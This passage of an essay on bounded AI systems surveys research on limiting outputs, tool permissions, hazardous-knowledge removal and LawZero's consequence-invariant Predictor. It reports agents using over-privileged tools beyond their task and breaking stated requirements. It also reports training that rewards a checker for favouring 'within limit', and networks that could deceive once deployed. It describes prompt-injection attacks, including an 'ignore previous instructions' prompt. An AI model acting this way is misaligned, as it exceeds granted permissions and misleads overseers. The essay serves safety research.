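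A crash is also an output, so if the model can make the program fail, the observer sees a fourth possible result and the limit rises to 2 bits. Power consumption and electromagnetic signals can also carry information, and Shumailov and colleagues expect attackers to exploit such side channels.

A wider answer format can leak even more information. Suppose inspectors find the one-line answers unhelpful and ask for a comment of up to 500 characters. Even if limited to lower-case letters and spaces, the comment can carry about 2,377 bits, which is more than 1,000 of the original answers could carry together.

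### Rules on tool calls

The compute checker needs no tools if someone else delivers its records, but an airline's booking agent must be able to look up and cancel tickets. For bounded systems that have to take actions like these, security engineers apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

Language models often violate this principle when they can choose which tools to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do it, three of which had more power than necessary. In one task, an agent has to change the name of an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or master credentials that can alter every directory in the company.

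The narrower tools sometimes returned a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used an over-powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrower one was still untried. Failures made the models more likely to do this. GPT-5.2 started with an over-powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying a single narrower tool and in 35 after trying two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on the same tasks by labelling every tool with a score from 1 to 10 for how much power it gave. In the best case, a version of the Qwen model, premature use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1% of tasks. But the labels mostly just delayed the use of powerful tools. The model tried each narrow tool once, got an error each time and then turned to a powerful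 one, although a second attempt with a narrow tool would have worked. It still used a powerful tool at some point in 73% of tasks, compared with 77.2% without the labels. When Parkinson and colleagues also instructed the model to prefer the least powerful tool, the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's rate of safe success from 64.36% to 98.48%. The model still occasionally took actions it wasn't authorized to take, and the paper concludes that such training does not replace permission checks outside the model. Those checks can completely rule out a forbidden action, as long as someone can write down what is forbidden.

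*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents software that compares every tool call an agent makes with a list of rules before the call runs. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may pass to it, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a messaging service. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model reads. The agent follows the instruction and tries to send the email. No rule allows the agent to send emails, so the attempt fails, and the agent then posts the summary.

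An agent with varied tasks may discover halfway through one that it needs another tool. In Progent, a language model proposes changes to the rules, and an exact logic solver checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. Changes that permit nothing new take effect at once, while changes that would widen the agent's permissions need someone's approval.

On two standard sets of attacks, Progent cut the success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents remained about as useful. On the first set, only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval. The guarantee depends on who approves the changes, since an operator can set Progent to approve every request automatically.

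Other designs aim for formal guarantees. The proofs in *Trident* (2026) hold for any answer the model's interface permits, even if the model ignores its instructions, but they assume that the basic rules stay fixed during a task and that the user is trustworthy. *APPA* (2026) labels data with who may read it and how far to trust it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people allowed to read both, and it takes the lower of the two trust levels. A model inside APPA can still do its job badly, but it "cannot manufacture authorization".

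### Why a narrow task helps

Rules are easier to write for a system with a narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of AI agents and found only seven that stated requirements precisely enough to verify. Five of the seven had general rules for an agent's behaviour, and all five concerned agents with a specific job.

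Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements for three such agents: an airline's booking agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. They used language models to write most of the medical requirements, because the original tests had none. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 95% of those 93, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

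Without the checks, the agents broke at least one of these enforceable requirements in 20 to 78% of tasks, even though the prompt stated them. The checks eliminated these violations by rejecting every call that would have broken a requirement. Task success did not fall, and for the in-car assistant it rose from 59 to 72%, perhaps because an error message explained what was wrong and let the agent try something else.

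Narrow permissions cause more trouble when the tasks vary. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, simulated a company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, weighted by risk. Restricting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total. Using a small model to read each task and grant only the permissions that task seemed to need removed 84.4%. But about 21% of tasks then lacked a permission they required, which exceeded the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use.

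A bounded system largely avoids this problem. The compute checker does the same task every time, so engineers can write its permissions once and test them thoroughly before anyone relies on them.

If the countries want the checker to fetch its own records after all, they could restrict it at several levels, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes. They could show it only one tool, which can read records but not change them. They could let it use that tool only when a check requires it, and only for the data centre and month under review. The tool would return only the figures on computing use. If the checker could pass work to other agents, those agents would need equally narrow permissions.

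Even this tool would weaken the limit on leaks, because a request for a record is also an output. If the checker could choose among 10,000 data centres, each choice could carry up to 13.3 bits to whoever runs the record store, over eight times as much as the checker's final answer. Selecting the records by a fixed schedule would be safer.

### When the approved answer is false

None of these limits ensures that an answer is true. The millionaires' filter allows the word "first" whether or not the first millionaire is richer. Hong and colleagues' rules for tool calls had the same problem. They could stop an agent from cancelling the wrong ticket but not from making up information.

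A small experiment by Shumailov and colleagues shows how badly a model can perform within a narrow format. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long out of date, networks of connected points, written out as tables. It had to say whether a proposed colouring gave every pair of connected points different colours, and it was right only 35% of the time. The model did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring. In the compute checker, the model could similarly find the relevant figures in messy records and leave an ordinary program to add them up and compare the total with the cap.

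That would prevent errors in arithmetic, but the developer under inspection also supplies the records, and could hide a prompt injection in a notes field telling the model to answer "within limit". Strict rules on inputs help, because a form that accepts only numbers and listed codes leaves little room for instructions. But the more the form leaves out, the less a language model is needed to interpret, and the more of the work an ordinary program could do.

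The countries would want a model that everyone can inspect, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that attackers can then experiment on their own copy until they find an input that fools it. Even a perfect model will give the wrong answer if the records are forged.

Statelessness can also cause mistakes. A developer might divide one large training run into two parts, each below the cap, and report them in different months. A checker that keeps no record of the first part can't add it to the second. To catch this, inspectors would have to supply both months' records together, so they, or whoever wrote the rules they follow, must already have anticipated the trick.

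A false "within limit" could do more harm than having no checker, because a forbidden training run would continue with official approval and inspectors might stop looking. A false "over limit" could be just as serious. If that answer automatically cut the power, a 1.58-bit message would be enough to shut down a data centre.

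## Limiting what the system knows and can do

An output filter restricts a model's abilities without removing them. If the filter fails, or someone steals the model and runs it without the filter, all of those abilities become available. A model that had never learned to design a pathogen or break into a computer would be safer in both cases, but it would still need to be able to do its job.

### The Bounded AI proposal

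In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Justin Shovelain start from the pessimistic assumption that nobody will slow AI development enough, or learn to align very powerful systems in time. They suggest building systems that are very good in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Their proposal also covers systems that do many tasks, such as an assistant that does almost any routine work on its user's computer.

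Bagiński and Shovelain imagine every combination of abilities as a point in a space with one dimension per ability. Combinations above one threshold are enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence. Combinations above a higher threshold allow an AI to have effects that nobody can limit or interrupt. Bagiński and Shovelain conjecture that systems between the two thresholds, in what they call the Goldilocks Zone, can be both useful and safe. They leave open how big the zone is and whether it exists.

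Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has helped biologists a great deal, and it cannot take over anything. They also pointed out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, so ability in one area does not guarantee ability in another. But an accidental gap like this offers little protection, because the next model may not have it.

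They use a four-cell table to describe how bounded a system is. The rows separate effects inside the system's domain from effects outside it, and the columns show how large the effects can be and whether people can interrupt them. The table for the compute checker might look like this:

| | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | A wrong answer about one training run | Yes, if inspectors review the answer before anyone acts on it |
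| Outside the domain | A leak of about 1.58 bits per answer | No, because nobody can take back a leaked secret |

A system counts as bounded if the four entries in the table are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. People usually have less control over the outside world than over the domain, so the limits on outside effects should be tighter. The designers also need to understand the domain well enough to fill in the table. Bagiński and Shovelain therefore exclude automating AI safety research as a whole, but not automating subtasks that people can check.

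A model is distinct from the system built around it. The model gains abilities when someone connects it to tools or to software that lets it act over many steps, and loses abilities when a monitor blocks certain behaviour. The whole system determines the effects on the world. But a model good enough at hacking could disable its monitor, so some limits have to be in the model itself.

For each use, the proposal lists the abilities a system needs and those it must not have. A laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It must not be good at manipulating people or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. The required and forbidden abilities seem fairly separate in this case. The lists work less well for an agent that writes software, which must be good at software engineering but unable to introduce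 security flaws deliberately, because any competent programmer can introduce such flaws. The proposal therefore depends on how far developers can separate one ability from another.

### Leaving material out of the training data

The most direct method is to remove a subject from a model's training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms. The stricter of two filters discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The milder filter ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the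 computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Many of the biology questions give away their answers. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this version. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

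The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

Discarding whole documents is imprecise, because a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from fragments in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

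The largest model trained on the filtered data, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents instead had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The models with filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other sciences. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

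Filtering depends on recognising what to remove, and it can remove harmless documents by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that to catch 98% of hazardous documents, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* would have to flag more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Filtering also requires training a new model from scratch for each new combination of abilities.

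### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and each training example adjusts them slightly. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that lets the developer control which weights an example may adjust. For instance, the developer might let biology articles adjust only a small reserved group of weights, then set that group to zero after training.

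Shilov and colleagues tried an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. During training on some of the articles on other subjects, they switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, the same number that a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed to learn it. A model treated with RMU, a common method of suppressing knowledge after training, needed only 50. Shilov and colleagues' method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

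The method also works well despite labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The reserved weights were already handling Spanish, so training on the unlabelled stories mostly adjusted those weights too.

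In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 possible versions. The results stayed close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the missing ability.

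Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead modified existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer and trained the model to send hazardous text mainly to these. They then deleted the new experts and applied RMU lightly to the remaining model.

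The table shows the results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, beside those for RMU alone. "Hazardous biology" is the score on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. "General knowledge" is the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

| | Original model | After removal | After further ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, removable experts | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
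| Hazardous biology, RMU alone | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| General knowledge, removable experts | 82.4% | 77.2% | 78.7% |
| General knowledge, RMU alone | 82.4% | 82.4% | 82.0% |

The further training used general instructions with the life-science material removed, so RMU's effect mostly disappeared without anyone trying to undo it. However, the comparison favours the removable experts, because Jin and colleagues put them back before the further training and deleted them again afterwards, so that most of any hazardous knowledge the model relearned would be stored in them and deleted too. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the finished model does not have those experts. The figures therefore do not measure how well the released model would resist retraining by an outsider.

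Some hazardous knowledge also stays outside the new experts. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting these experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU step lowered it to 29.6%, but after further training it rose to 55.0%.

### Removing an ability after training

RMU is one of many unlearning methods, which retrain a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. Unlearning takes little compute, but the knowledge usually remains in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which further training recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. The paper attributes this to the methods mainly altering the most prominent patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily reverses. The paper's own method also alters minor patterns, and those changes mostly survive further training.

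In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues showed that a model can retain an ability that its outputs no longer reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one.

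A blank model trained to imitate the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Distillation, which trains a fresh model to copy another model's behaviour, therefore does not transfer hidden abilities. In practice, developers have no English-only model to imitate, but they can suppress the ability with ordinary unlearning and then distil the result.

Training a blank model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

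```
new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise
```

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the suppressed model. A higher α made the ability harder to restore but required more training. At the strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as perfect data filtering did, using 60 to 80% as much computing power.

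That result comes from small models that had learned languages or arithmetic. When the researchers applied the method to Gemma 2, an existing model with 2 billion parameters, it made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original model had learned from.

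*DUET* (2026) applies distillation to a model that has only been told to withhold a subject. When the original model was instructed not to reveal facts about Harry Potter, its score on questions about the books fell from 40.0 to 4.5, but the score rose to 37.6 when a user told the model to ignore previous instructions. A distilled copy scored 6.0 without this attack and 7.3 with it. However, the attack uses only a prompt and is much weaker than retraining.

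### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A small model trained on nothing but its task can fail to learn it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of ones and zeros was odd or even. Four easy problems each involved four positions, and a hard problem involved all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five problems, 27 learned the hard one, while none of the 40 trained only on the hard problem did, even after 2 billion examples. The 27 apparently learned the easy problems first and then combined the answers.

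A compute checker trained only on data-centre records might fail in the same way, because interpreting a log depends on simpler skills that models learn from ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues warn that their puzzle is contrived, and note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from broad text. Someone would have to try training a checker to find out whether it is more like the puzzle or the self-driving car.

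If broad training is necessary, developers could train a general model and then prune it, removing the parts the task does not use. This is harder when skills share parts of the network, as Michaud and colleagues often found they did. After they pruned some networks as much as they could while keeping one skill, a little retraining still brought back part of an unrelated skill. They solved this in the puzzle networks with extra training that pushed unneeded weights towards zero.

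Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to specialise it in predicting Python code. After some further training, it made no difference whether they had removed the parts that seemed least important for Python or parts chosen at random. The ability was apparently spread through the whole network. Pruning still produced a good small model with less data than training one from scratch. But they did not test what else the pruned models could do, so they did not show that pruning had narrowed the models' abilities.

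The underlying disagreement is about what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the few they need. If its skills all come from one general method of reasoning, a narrow model may have to contain most of that method to be equally good at its task.

### Supplying what the model lacks

A model can use knowledge it never learned if someone puts that knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and their filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A further safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of the subject prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a passage containing the answer. An online search tool can also supply the missing knowledge, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points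 out.

This is a serious weakness in a public chatbot, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents themselves. It matters much less for a system with strict limits on its inputs. The compute checker's input form accepts only numbers and listed codes, so nobody can use it to teach the system virology.

Retraining is also less of a threat to the checker than to a model that anyone can download and modify. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to prevent a released model from later acquiring an ability it never had. The countries that use the checker have an easier problem, which is to make sure that nobody replaces it with a modified copy. Even if they publish its weights for everyone to examine, and somebody trains a copy to write malware, that copy does not check the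 records.

### Skills that overlap

Neither safeguard helps if the task requires a dangerous skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. The paper also lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved.

Even when the separation works, performance on neighbouring subjects falls. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, biology and health accounted for 57 to 75% of the points lost on general-knowledge questions, though they made up only 15% of those questions. That loss would be a problem for a medical assistant but would not affect the compute checker's work.

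Nearly all of these experiments removed a body of knowledge, such as virology, medicine or Spanish. Bagiński and Shovelain's lists also forbid more general skills, such as persuading people and getting around safety measures. These are probably much harder to remove. Virology appears mainly in texts about virology, but people persuade, deceive and make plans in novels, news reports and emails. A filter that removed all of these would leave little text to train on.

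### What the compute checker needs

The checker's task is unusually undemanding in this respect, since it requires little knowledge of the world.

| Ability | Does the checker need it? | Could developers leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records in different formats | Yes | No |
| Knowing how training runs use chips and time | Yes | No |
| Noticing records that contradict each other | Yes | No, and it overlaps with knowing how to forge them |
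| Adding up computing use | No, an ordinary program can do it | Probably not entirely, but it is harmless |
| Biology, chemistry and weapons | No | Yes, largely |
| Breaking into computers | No | Partly, because it overlaps with understanding computer systems |
| Persuading people and making long-term plans | No | Doubtful if the model learns from ordinary text |

A system that can detect forged records will unavoidably have some of the skills needed to forge them, but it can't forge anything if it can only give three answers. That limit also leaves it almost no room to persuade anyone. The countries would be relying on this output filter to block both abilities, and a thief who stole the model would get them too. But the thief would gain little if general models with the same skills were already available to download.

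A model can favour one developer only if it can distinguish that developer's records from others'. Inspectors could replace company names with codes, but a model that had read widely about the AI industry might still recognise a company from the size of its data centre or the chips it uses. Leaving articles about the industry out of the training data would make this harder. It would not help if the examples used to train the model for checking rewarded it for answering "within limit" whenever it saw a particular arrangement of chips, because it could then favour the company that used that arrangement without knowing the company's name.

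## Limiting what the system is trained to aim at

A system with few abilities and only three possible answers can still favour one answer over another, most likely because of how it was trained. Suppose a developer trains the compute checker by rewarding it whenever inspectors accept its answer. Inspectors rarely question "within limit" because nobody objects to it, while "over limit" starts weeks of argument. The checker would therefore get more reward by answering "within limit" in doubtful cases, even though nobody intended this.

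Developers train today's chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. When the reward comes from people's approval, the model can become sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Several researchers have looked for ways to train a system so that it has no incentive to influence what happens after it answers.

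LawZero's Scientist AI is the most fully developed of these designs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor can be asked about any subject, so it is not a bounded system, but its training method could also be used to train a system with one narrow task.

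### Claims, facts and probabilities

A language model first learns to predict the next word of human text. This teaches it to write as people do, including people who flatter, deceive or fight for survival. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to explain such text without imitating it, so they begin by converting all the training data. They record direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results as facts, and everything else as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The converted data includes only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true.

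For the compute checker, a developer's log would count as a claim by the developer, while a reading from a sealed electricity meter might count as a measurement. An instruction hidden in the log would only be evidence that somebody wrote it, so the checker would have no reason to obey it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect some protection from prompt injection, but their safety argument does not cover such attacks. They specify what the conversion must achieve but have not yet supplied an algorithm for it.

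Next, training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from starting with some initial beliefs and updating them on the evidence:

```
P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)
```

Here y is the statement, x is the context, D_n is the fixed set of n training records, and P_0 gives the initial probabilities. Suppose inspectors think 1% of developers forge their logs. They then find that a data centre used twice as much electricity as its log implies. Such a discrepancy occurs with 50% of forged logs and, because of faulty equipment, with 1% of honest ones. The probability that the log is forged is then 0.01 × 0.5 divided by (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 34%.

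Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the evidence, such as "the operator forged the log" or "the cooling system is faulty". The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over them. When someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes of the claim. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of claims.

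Bengio and colleagues call the resulting answers honest in a narrow sense. The answers can still be wrong, but they depend on the data and the initial beliefs, not on what effect they will have.

Finally, ordinary program code around the Predictor determines whether to release an answer. It uses a guardrail, a check that blocks an output or action judged too risky. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The code then uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the harms on the designers' list would be if the user received this answer and if the user did not. The estimate if the user received it is 30%, which is far too high, so the code withholds the prediction.

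The guardrail compares the two figures by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If the risk without an answer were 1%, an answer that raised it to 30% would add about 3.7 to the log-odds, and one that raised it to 2% would add about 0.7. A threshold of 1 would block the first answer and allow the second.

### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster who can influence events can make a forecast come true. In LawZero's example, a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly on purpose. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true has the same incentive if its forecasts affect what people do.

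Consequence invariance means that no training signal depends on what the system's deployed answers bring about. The Predictor's score depends only on how well its probabilities fit the fixed data. Developers may not reward it for the effects of its answers, real or predicted, or use those effects to choose among saved versions of it. When asked, the Predictor can still forecast what its answers would cause, as it forecasts anything else. Developers may also record the real effects and include them in the data for a later training run.

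This rule applies to institutions as well as programmers. If governments replaced the compute checker each time it reported a violation, they would end up with a version that reported none, even if the training program was neutral.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor that gives the corresponding answers in the relabelled world. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two alike at every step t:

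```
ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1))
```

Here ν is the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next. If training were more likely to move to predictors whose answers led to heads, the equation would not hold.

The main example is a point that moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. The published forecast influences the odds of each direction, which can vary between 25% and 75%. A predictor that is itself consequence-invariant cannot steer the point to position 5 from both sides, because it must push the point towards −5 on one side of the line as strongly as it pushes it towards 5 on the other. It could still steer the point to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The property therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not all of them.

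The symmetry is also hard to confirm by examining a system's answers. Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make some lopsided errors. They therefore need a separate argument that these errors will not add up to something dangerous.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

That argument starts with a specified harm, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of this harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that would take many coordinated errors or a few very large ones.

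They sort all possible predictors into bands by loss, a number that measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. Their theorem is:

```
probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

- **R_shell** is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within any band.

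C_bad compares predictors only within bands of similar loss, so it measures whether training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones that perform about equally well. Without the bands, it would also count the improvement in accuracy that training is supposed to produce. That improvement is enormous, because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks.

The proof starts with each band, where the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times its share at the start, which is at most R_shell. The average over the bands therefore cannot exceed the same limit.

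The limit depends heavily on C_bad. For example, with invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by 100 million, the limit rises to one in ten. With a factor of 10 billion, the formula gives 10, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

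Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. The safety claim therefore depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors occurred in 1% of predictors, independently of the rest, all of them would occur together in one predictor in 10^20,000. This is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because the same network judges all 10,000 messages. If it has learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, it may make the same mistake every time. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all 10,000 would occur together in 1% of predictors.

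The case for a small C_bad is that training has nothing to guide it towards the dangerous predictors. Consequence invariance removes any reward for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only if some feature that it does respond to happened to go with danger. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues break the limit for each band into four parts:

```
dangerous share ≤ exp(hints + starting bias + number of patterns − rarity)
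```

"Hints" measures how well the features visible to training, such as the size of its adjustments, identify dangerous predictors. "Starting bias" allows for random networks that are not spread evenly through the band. "Number of patterns" is the logarithm of the number of different combinations of errors that could cause the harm. "Rarity" grows with the number of independent ways in which predictors can differ. If rarity were 1,000 and the other three terms added up to 100, the limit would be e^−900, which is practically zero. But rarity could be much lower if harmful errors hardly affected the loss. If it were 50 and the other terms still added up to 100, the limit would be e^50, which is too large to rule anything out.

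I find the argument about C_bad reasonable but incomplete. It shows that developers would not be rewarding danger, which is an improvement over training on approval. But the features that make a predictor accurate could still be related to those that make it dangerous, and only experiments on trained networks could settle whether they are.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses, or test whether the features visible to training predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

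A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe too. This does not guarantee that a network is safe at any particular point in its training. Both results also assume that a long series of individually acceptable answers stays safe as a whole. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects accumulated, a one-in-a-million risk would grow to about 2%.

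### Outside the guarantee

The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It does not cover people who misuse the predictions, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the Predictor, or training data deliberately chosen to produce a harmful result.

Misuse matters most for a general overseer. If a government asked it which citizens were likely to organise a protest, the guardrail would block the answer only if the designers had listed political repression as a harm, and the government itself might choose the designers.

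LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may hold for training the Predictor, but there is a trade-off in the whole system. In the toxin example, the guardrail withholds an answer because the answer may be accurate enough to use.

### Three objections

Some predictions affect the outcome they predict. Suppose a bank publishes an estimate of its risk of collapse. If the estimate is low, customers stay calm and the real risk is 2%, but if it is high, they withdraw their money and the real risk is 90%. Both 2% and 90% would be correct once published. A system that could choose which one to predict would have power over whether the bank collapses, even if all its predictions were accurate.

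Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor should not make this choice. They treat the published figure as an action in the world, and the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible figure q. A figure is consistent if the Predictor still gives the same answer after taking its publication into account:

```
q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))
```

The outer code then picks among the consistent figures by rules that people have written and audited, such as preferring the one that leads to the least harm. Sometimes no figure is consistent, because a forecast of heavy traffic may keep drivers away and a forecast of light traffic may attract them. The code can then choose the figure with the smallest gap between forecast and outcome. This addresses the worry about a hidden preference in the network, but it gives whoever writes the rules the power to choose among the figures.

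Another objection is that a network might come to seek goals without being rewarded for it. Predicting what a general or an engineer will do involves working through plans, so training for accuracy could produce a network that plans. If such a network acquired a goal of its own, it could answer accurately throughout training and mislead people afterwards. On a fixed set of past data, its answers might look the same as an honest network's.

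One reason to doubt that training would produce a deceptive network is that training proceeds by small adjustments. A network with a partly formed tendency to deceive would sometimes misclassify training as real use and distort a forecast in a way that would influence events. The forecast would be less accurate, so the next adjustment would weaken the tendency. A second reason is that a network that behaves well in training could fail afterwards in many ways, and most of them, such as crashing, don't involve pursuing a goal.

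Bengio and colleagues argue that such a network, whatever its origin, would need a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to do serious harm, and that the theorem already counts such networks as dangerous predictors. They do not try to show that such a network is impossible. They add that the Predictor is stateless, so it cannot store a plan between questions. But a fixed bias in the weights can coordinate answers without a stored plan. For example, a network that underrated every risk from one company's products would skew all its answers in the same direction. The objection therefore still depends on whether C_bad is small.

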